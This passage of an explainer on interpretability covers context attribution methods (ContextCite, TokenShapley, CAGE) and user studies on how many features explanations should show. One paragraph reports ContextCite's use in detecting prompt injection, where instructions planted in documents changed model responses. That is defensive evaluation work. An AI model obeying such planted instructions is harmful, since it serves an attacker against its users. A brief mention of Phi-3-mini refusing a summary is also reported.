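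Like the image classifiers described earlier, text models can be confident about meaningless fragments. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, showed this with *input reduction*, which repeatedly deletes the least important word as long as the prediction stays the same. When they reduced the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to the single word "did", a model answering from a passage of text gave the same answer, and its confidence rose from 78% to 91%. People did much worse on the shortened inputs than on the originals.

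Feng and colleagues also found that training models to be less certain about such fragments left more meaningful words after reduction, without lowering accuracy on normal inputs.

### Tracing a generated statement to its sources

Large language models often answer questions using documents in the prompt. The features are then *sources*, such as sentences or whole documents, and the output to explain is a statement the model generated. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) call this task *context attribution* in *ContextCite*.

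"ContextCite: Attributing Model Generation to Context" distinguishes sources that caused a model to generate a statement from sources that support the statement. If the model misreads a sentence and makes a false claim as a result, the sentence caused the claim but no source supports it. If the model learned a fact in training, a source may support the statement without having caused it. ContextCite uses a version of LIME's sparse regression to look for causes.

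1. It makes random *ablations* of the prompt, each of which keeps every source with probability 1/2 and deletes the others.
2. It runs the model on each shortened prompt to find the probability p of the original statement.
3. It converts p to log-odds, which have no upper or lower limit and so suit a linear model better.
4. It fits a Lasso that predicts the log-odds from which sources were present. Each source's weight is its score, and the user sees the sources with the highest scores.

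Cohen-Wang and colleagues used between 32 and 256 ablations. In one example, 32 were enough for a prompt of 98 sentences. An ordinary regression would need at least as many ablations as sources. With a Lasso, if only k of d sources matter, the number needed grows roughly in proportion to k·log(d), so a longer document requires few extra ablations. Using 32 ablations takes about 32 times as much computation as generating the response, but they can run in parallel and be reused for every statement in the response.

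The researchers tested the method on two small language models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, using two question-answering datasets and one news-summary dataset. In one test, they deleted the one, three or five sources with the highest scores and measured how far the statement's log-probability fell. For the other, the *linear datamodeling score*, they removed new random sets of sources and computed the rank correlation between the sum of the remaining sources' scores and the statement's actual probability.

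With 32 ablations, ContextCite matched or beat attention weights, gradients, text similarity and deleting one source at a time. More ablations improved its results. Attention weights did nearly as well for Llama-3-8B but poorly for Phi-3-mini. ContextCite also found more influential sources than Kernel SHAP, especially with few ablations.

Using words instead of sentences as sources gave lower linear datamodeling scores. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest this is because a statement depends on more words than sentences, and words depend more strongly on each other than sentences do. But sentences can depend on each other too. If a prompt mentions John, then Charlie, and then says that "he" sometimes visits San Francisco, deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "he" refer to John.

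The researchers also tested ContextCite on documents with planted instructions that changed the model's response, an attack called *prompt injection*. The correct answer was therefore known, and they checked whether ContextCite ranked the planted text first. They report a success rate above 95%, but the rate was lower on Phi-3-mini, at 90% for handwritten attacks and 85% for computer-optimised ones. It was 99% for optimised attacks on Llama-3-8B.

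At least one of the apparent failures may have been a correct attribution. Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article about a town in New York, and ContextCite gave the highest score to a sentence about a Vietnam War protester's self-immolation. The model refused to discuss that subject even without the planted text.

### Single words and reasoning steps

A user may want to check one name or number instead of a whole sentence. *TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses Shapley values to connect each *token* (a word or part of a word) in the response to tokens in the context. Calculating these values exactly would require running the language model on too many subsets, so the method uses a simpler stand-in.

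For every token in the context, the method stores the token itself and a vector representing the words before it. To explain a response token, it finds the K stored entries whose preceding words are most similar to those before the response token. These entries vote for the next token, and more similar entries get more weight. A subset is worth 1 if its vote produces the response token and 0 otherwise. For this voting model, the time needed to compute exact Shapley values grows only with the square of the number of tokens.

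Xiao and colleagues report that their method improved accuracy by 11–23% on two benchmarks for attributing individual tokens. But its formula gives a positive score only to context tokens identical to the response token. If the response gives someone's age as 34 because the context gives a birth year of 1990, "1990" can't get a positive score. The method also doesn't test whether the language model used the matching passage, so it is better suited to finding text that supports a response than text that caused it.

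ContextCite can also miss the birth year when the response itself states it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe a response that gives the person's birth year and then the age. When the method deletes the source and calculates the probability of the statement about age, the model can still use the birth year from its first statement, so the source may get a score near zero.

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, address this with a method called CAGE. It uses an existing scoring method to estimate how strongly each generated sentence depends on every source and every earlier generated sentence. It sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1. It then multiplies the rescaled scores along each path from a source to the statement and adds up the products.

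Suppose the statement about age gets 80% of its influence from the statement about the birth year and 10% directly from each of two sources, A and B. The statement about the birth year gets 90% of its influence from A and 10% from B. The total influence of A on the age is then 0.1 + 0.8·0.9 = 0.82, and that of B is 0.1 + 0.8·0.1 = 0.18. If we counted only the direct shares, A and B would look equally important. If W is the matrix of all the direct shares and I is the identity matrix, W(I − W)⁻¹ gives all the totals.

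Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on four language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using tasks that require several steps of reasoning. They report average improvements of up to 40%, and 134% in the best case, over methods that ignore the intermediate steps. They didn't compare CAGE with ContextCite.

The rescaling can make a statement appear to have a source when it has none. If the model answers from what it learned in training, two sources might have direct scores of only 0.002 and 0.001. CAGE would turn these into 67% and 33%, while ContextCite would leave both near zero. Setting negative scores to zero also hides any source that made the statement less likely. Walker and Ewetz describe the graph as an abstraction that does not directly represent the model's internal computation.

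### When two documents contain the same fact

Suppose two documents in the prompt contain the same fact. The model outputs the fact with 95% probability if the prompt contains at least one of the documents, and with 5% probability if it contains neither. Deleting either document alone leaves the probability at 95%, so both get a score of zero.

ContextCite does better in this case. When the first document is present, the log-odds are 2.94. When it is absent, the second is present half the time, so the log-odds are 2.94 half the time and −2.94 otherwise, for an average of zero. Each document therefore scores 2.94, less a small reduction due to the Lasso, and both can appear on the list. But the scores imply that deleting one document would lower the log-odds by 2.94, when it would have no effect.

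Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the linear model to fail when many sources hold the same information. The example shows how quickly this happens as the number of copies grows, because a copy affects the output only when an ablation deletes all the others.

| Documents containing the fact | Expected score of each | Chance that none of 32 ablations deletes them all |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.94 | 0.01% |
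| 5 | 0.37 | 36% |
| 10 | 0.01 | 97% |

If no ablation deletes all the copies, the probability never changes and every copy scores zero. With ten copies, this would happen 78% of the time even with 256 ablations. The user would see no source for a fact that ten documents contain, just as if the model had relied on its training. Cohen-Wang and colleagues recommend checking the linear model on a few extra ablations, but those would rarely delete all ten copies either, so the linear model would appear accurate. Exact Shapley values would decline more slowly, to 0.59 for each of ten copies, because they give more weight to small subsets.

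Scoring sources jointly can reveal the duplication. In the example with two documents, let a and b be 1 if the respective document is present and 0 if it is absent. The log-odds are then exactly

−2.94 + 5.89·a + 5.89·b − 5.89·a·b.

The negative score for the pair shows that the second document adds nothing once the first is present. Ten copies would also produce joint effects among larger groups. *SPEX*, the method behind the text experiments mentioned earlier, searches for such effects in long inputs without testing every combination, relying on only a few of them being important. Testing even every pair would take too long, since a Wikipedia article of 166 sentences, the average in one of ContextCite's datasets, has 13,695 pairs.

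Repeated backward selection, which Carter and colleagues used to find alternative subsets, would find each document in turn, but the first search alone would take 13,861 runs for 166 sentences. Merging sentences that contain the same fact and deleting them together takes fewer runs, and the merged source gets the full score of 5.89. Text similarity can help identify which sentences to merge, although similar sentences may differ in a crucial number.

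Two more runs can at least show whether a list has missed copies. The first deletes all the listed sources together. If the statement remains likely, the second deletes the whole context. If the statement then becomes unlikely, the unlisted sources must also contain enough information to produce it. If it is still likely, the model probably didn't need the documents.

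## How many features to report, and what people do with them

Every method that produces a short list of features needs a rule for when the list is long enough. The usual rules depend on how much information each extra feature adds. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) includes a curve that shows how these rules differ. Guo and Spiess used survey data on 1,521 homes around Minneapolis and St Paul to simulate a reader who sees only k features of a home and guesses its price and its other features. They scaled the error so that a reader who sees no features scores 1.

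| Features shown | Error, features chosen for each home | Reduction per added feature | Error, same features for every home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | – | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.392 | 0.608 | 0.762 |
| 2 | 0.292 | 0.100 | 0.648 |
| 3 | 0.249 | 0.043 | 0.575 |
| 4 | 0.223 | 0.026 | 0.517 |
| 5 | 0.205 | 0.018 | 0.473 |
| 8 | 0.173 | 0.011 | 0.412 |
| 10 | 0.160 | 0.006 | 0.385 |
| 43 (all but price) | 0.236 | – | 0.236 |

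On the curve for features chosen separately for each home, k = 5 gives five features. A penalty of λ = 0.05 per feature gives two, because the third reduces the error by only 0.043. Lowering the penalty to λ = 0.02 gives four. A sufficiency threshold gives three features if the maximum allowed error is 0.25, and at least six if it is 0.2.

The last rule looks for the bend, or *elbow*, where the curve flattens out. One common version draws a straight line between the two ends of the curve and picks the point furthest below it. The elbow is at two features if we plot the curve up to ten, at one if we stop at five, and at about five if we include all 43. Its position therefore depends on where we end the plot as well as on the data.

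The order in which features are added also affects how many are needed. For lists that are the same for every home, Guo and Spiess compared two orders. The first ranks features by how much each helps alone. It starts with the home's size, bathrooms, total rooms, bedrooms and floors, which largely repeat the same information. The second takes account of the features already chosen, and follows size with the type of building and whether the owner also owns the lot. Getting the error below 0.5 takes nine or ten features in the first order and five in the second. A list can therefore be long because its features are correlated.

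### What extra length costs the reader

None of these rules accounts for the person reading the list. People often argue for short explanations by citing the psychologist George Miller's 1956 estimate that working memory holds about seven items. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) mention this estimate but point out that deciding how long an explanation should be takes experiments. Readers can also look back at a printed list, so memory may not be the main limit.

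The researchers recruited 600 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, 100 for each of six experiments. Participants saw a description of an alien's situation, rules about what it likes to eat, and a recommended meal. They had to say whether the recommendation followed from the rules. A second version replaced the meals with drugs and the situations with symptoms. To test the effect of length, the researchers used sets of two, six or ten rules. They excluded people who failed practice questions, which left 88 participants in the food version and 73 in the medical one.

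Each extra line added 3.8 seconds to the response time in the food version and 3.3 seconds in the medical version, so ten lines took about half a minute longer than two. Satisfaction fell by 0.17 and 0.19 points per line, respectively, on a ten-point scale. Accuracy fell slightly, and the drop was clearly significant only in the medical version. But the instructions put accuracy before speed, and the practice questions had screened out many of the people likely to make mistakes, so a harder task would mostly have led to longer response times.

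Adding a new concept slowed people down more than adding a line did. Each concept that the rules defined and then used, such as "windy" for an alien that is coughing or checking the news, added 8.4 seconds in the food version and 4.6 in the medical one. People were faster when the rules gave the full definition wherever it applied. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) extended the work to three tasks and again found that new concepts affected performance more than repeated variables did.

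These experiments used rules, and a reader has to search a set of rules for the one that applies. Every item on a feature list already applies to the instance, so each item probably takes less effort to read. The result about new concepts may apply better to feature lists. A label such as "credit utilisation", or a name invented for a group of merged features, could take a reader longer to understand than an additional familiar feature would.

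### Eight, sixteen or thirty-two concepts

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) directly varied the number of items in an explanation, but the items were visual concepts such as "bed" and "sofa". Each concept has a weight for each type of scene, and a scene's score is the sum of the weights of the concepts present in the photograph. The researchers used a Lasso-style penalty to favour fewer concepts, but one explanation of why a model labelled a photograph "bedroom" still included 37 concepts.

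They recruited 125 people and divided them into four groups. Three groups had explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and ticked the concepts they could see in each of ten photographs. The fourth saw example photographs instead. Everyone then guessed which of four classes the model had predicted. For the groups with concepts, the table gives the accuracy of the class that scored highest based on the concepts they ticked.

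| Explanation | Median time per photograph | Concepts recognised | Predictions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example photographs | 11.6 s | – | 60.0% |

With 32 concepts instead of 8, people took almost three times as long and were worse at recognising concepts, and the predictions did not improve. The evidence that concepts work slightly better than example photographs is weak, because accuracy varied a lot between participants.

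The researchers then showed people how often explanations of each length matched the model and asked which length they preferred. 33% chose 16 concepts, 28% chose 8, and 21% chose 32. Only 6% chose 64. In total, 60% chose at least 16 concepts, although the groups given 16 and 32 had predicted the model no better than the group given 8.

People may still have been right about what helps them, because the prediction task only used photographs for which the explanation, applied correctly, gave the model's answer. This removed the main advantage of longer explanations, which is that they match the model more often. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend fewer than 32 concepts, but this limit comes mostly from the stated preferences. Recognition was already worse with 16 concepts than with 8, and no group tried the task with four.

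People may cope with more features in a table than in a photograph, where they have to find each one first. For images, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) don't set a number. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, they search for minimal sets of concepts that preserve the prediction when they erase the other concepts from the model's internal representation. They report that a few short sets account for most of the images in a group.

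### Two reasons rather than four

Rachmut, Vasileiou and colleagues (2025) tested much shorter explanations in *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems*. Participants read why a program had scheduled two meetings at certain times and not at others. The length of an explanation was the number of people whose preferences it cited. The researchers recruited 130 people. Among those who passed the attention checks, 64 compared explanations of length two and three, and 63 compared explanations of length two and four.

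In the first group, 64% found the shorter explanation easier to understand, and the same share would rather give it to someone else. In the second group, these figures were 81% and 78%. The study measured preference and perceived ease, but didn't test whether people had understood either explanation. It used a single scheduling scenario.

In this setting, a short explanation can be complete. The program adds costs to the explanation, largest first, until the alternative is at least as costly as the actual schedule. For example, if the schedule has a cost of 2 and the alternative has a cost of 3 for one person and 2 for another, the 3 is enough to prove that the alternative is worse, so the explanation can leave out the other person. By contrast, removing a feature from an explanation of a prediction usually loses information, so readers may have more reason to want the third or fourth feature.

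### Features people understand

A list of five features is little use to someone who doesn't know what three of them mean. In *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate how well they understood each feature in two datasets. One has 19 features for predicting whether customers will leave a phone company, and the other has 24 medical and physical features for predicting whether someone smokes.

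For each dataset, the researchers chose five features in two ways. The first took the five most informative. The second kept the eight or nine most informative, up to the elbow of the importance curve, then took the five that people understood best. On the medical data, the second method replaced serum creatinine and GTP (a liver enzyme) with age and weight. The researchers then trained a new model on each set of five and used SHAP to write short explanations of its predictions. These followed a format like that of *Improving Explanations* (2026), which gives the prediction, then the features for and against it, with averages for comparison.

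Choosing understandable features barely changed the models' accuracy. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on the two classes, was 75.3% against 75.4% for the phone company and 75.5% against 75.4% for smoking. The limit of five features may have mattered more, since a model with all 24 medical features averaged 83.1%, even though the researchers hadn't tuned it as they had the smaller models. Shortening explanations by limiting the features a model can use can therefore make it much less accurate if the other features carry information.

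In one test, 59 people rated explanations of both kinds on a scale from 10 to 50. The understandable features scored 1.03 points higher for the phone company and 0.08 points higher for smoking, but neither difference was significant. In the other test, 60 people saw pairs of explanations and picked the one they understood better. They picked the understandable features in 185 of 300 choices for the phone company and 200 of 300 for smoking, significantly more often than chance.

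Comparing explanations side by side may reveal differences that separate ratings miss. But both tests measured how well people *felt* they understood, and Rossberg and colleagues suggest testing actual comprehension next. Familiar features can also overlap. For example, the understandable list for the phone company includes both monthly and total charges, and the total is presumably close to the monthly charge times the number of months. Every explanation used five features, so the study doesn't show whether three or eight would have been better.

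### Confidence and better decisions

A short, clear explanation might make people more confident without helping them decide. The experiments above leave this open because none measured both confidence and decision quality at different lengths. Narayanan and colleagues, however, describe a 2015 study by Bussone and colleagues in which very detailed explanations from a clinical support system increased trust but also led to over-reliance, while short or absent explanations prevented over-reliance but reduced trust. Narayanan and colleagues also cite a 2013 study by Kulesza and colleagues in which complete explanations helped people understand accurately how a recommendation system worked.

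More detail may therefore improve understanding and still make people too willing to accept the system's answer. Asking people whether they like or trust an explanation wouldn't reveal either effect. Guo and Spiess cite an analysis of 106 studies by Vaccaro and colleagues, who found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two did better alone. That result isn't specific to explanations, but it is a reason to measure the quality of people's final decisions.

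Few studies, even in 2025 and 2026, appear to test directly how the number of features affects people's decisions. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) describes an experiment that varied the format instead, showing the same feature importances as coloured highlighting, a bar chart or text. In its two-step version, participants made a choice from the data, saw the AI's suggestion, and then made a final choice. The same design could test whether extra features help people reject bad advice, by showing different groups three, five or ten features for the same suggestion and comparing their final choices.

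### Highlighting features for a decision-maker

Guo and Spiess study the reader's side with a mathematical model. An algorithm sees every feature of a case, chooses a set I of at most k features, and shows their values to a person who has to make a decision. The algorithm doesn't recommend anything, so the person can combine the highlighted features with what they already know. The person and the algorithm have the same goal, and the person knows how features are distributed in general. The model considers two ways to read the highlighting:

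- A *naive* reader uses only the values shown, and estimates the rest from P(X | X_I = x_I).
- A *sophisticated* reader also asks why the algorithm chose those features, and uses P(X | X_I = x_I, the algorithm chose I).

If a hiring tool highlights an applicant's hobbies, a naive manager guesses that the applicant's experience is about average, while a sophisticated one suspects that the experience wasn't worth mentioning. The probabilities the two managers assign are the two sides of the earlier condition for no feature leakage, so they draw different conclusions exactly when the choice of features leaks information.

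A rule for choosing features that is perfect for a sophisticated reader can be bad for a naive one. Suppose x1 is 0 or 1 and x2 is 0 or 9, with all four combinations equally likely, and the algorithm can show only one of the two features. It shows x1 if their sum is odd and x2 if it is even. A sophisticated reader, who takes this rule into account, can always work out both values. A naive reader, who ignores it, has an average squared error of 10.25, compared with 0.25 if the algorithm always showed x2.

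Finding the best rule for sophisticated readers is NP-hard even when the algorithm can show only one feature. For a naive reader and a fixed k, the algorithm can try every subset of up to k features for the case at hand. Guo and Spiess therefore recommend designing for naive readers. A sophisticated reader with correct beliefs does at least as well with the same list.

### When choosing for each case helps

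An algorithm that chooses features for each case could always choose the same ones, so its best rule for a naive reader is never worse than the best fixed list. When features are independent and either 0 or 1, and the reader has to guess all of them, it is best to report the features whose values are furthest from their averages.

For example, suppose half of all loan applicants rent their home and 10% have had a bankruptcy, independently of each other. The best fixed list of one feature always shows whether the applicant rents, because that is harder to guess. The reader still has to guess about bankruptcy, which leaves an average squared error of 0.09. Showing the bankruptcy when there is one, and otherwise showing whether the applicant rents, reduces the error to 0.034 for a naive reader. The error is 0.025 for a sophisticated reader, who infers that there was no bankruptcy when the list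 doesn't mention one. Choosing the feature separately for each person helps most when different people have unusual values in different features.

With correlated features, showing more can make a naive reader's guess worse. Suppose two features are never both 1, and the other three combinations are equally likely. If both are 0 and the reader sees nothing, the best guess for each is 1/3, which gives a total squared error of 2/9. If the reader learns that the first is 0, the best guess for the second rises to 1/2 and the error to 1/4. An algorithm could avoid this harm by showing nothing, but if it can show two features, showing both is better because it removes the error completely.

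In the housing simulation, choosing features separately for each home seems to help a lot. With ten features, the error is 0.160, compared with 0.385 for the best fixed list found. But the algorithm chose each feature by checking which one would bring the reader's guesses closest to the true values, including the home's price, which someone valuing a home wouldn't know. If most features of an expensive home suggest an average price, the algorithm can show the few that suggest a high one.

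This is probably also the main reason why ten features beat all 43. A reader who sees all 43 has only the price left to guess, and the remaining error of 0.236 comes from the part of the price that the features don't predict well. A shorter list can do better because the choice of features depends on the price. The same thing happened in the earlier tests of scoring methods when researchers explained the true label. Guo and Spiess instead attribute the result to weakly related features that add noise to the price estimate. Their algorithm did best when it could stop early for each home, with an error of 0.132, but its lists were then long, with a median of 25 features.

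One method Guo and Spiess tested shows each home's most unusual values, without using its price. It did worse than the best fixed list at every length, with an error of 0.460 for ten features. Because it ignores correlations, it isn't a fair test of choosing features without the price. A practical tool could use the price that a model predicts from all the features as its target, which their theory allows, but the simulation doesn't show how much of the advantage over a fixed list would remain.

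The simulations also show that readers can infer too much from a list. With three features chosen for each home, the sophisticated reader's error on the real homes was 0.264, slightly worse than the naive reader's 0.249. On artificial homes drawn from the distribution that the readers assumed, the sophisticated reader's error was 0.229, better than the naive reader's 0.271. Guessing why a feature is on the list helps only if the reader accurately understands both the data and the rule used to choose the feature.
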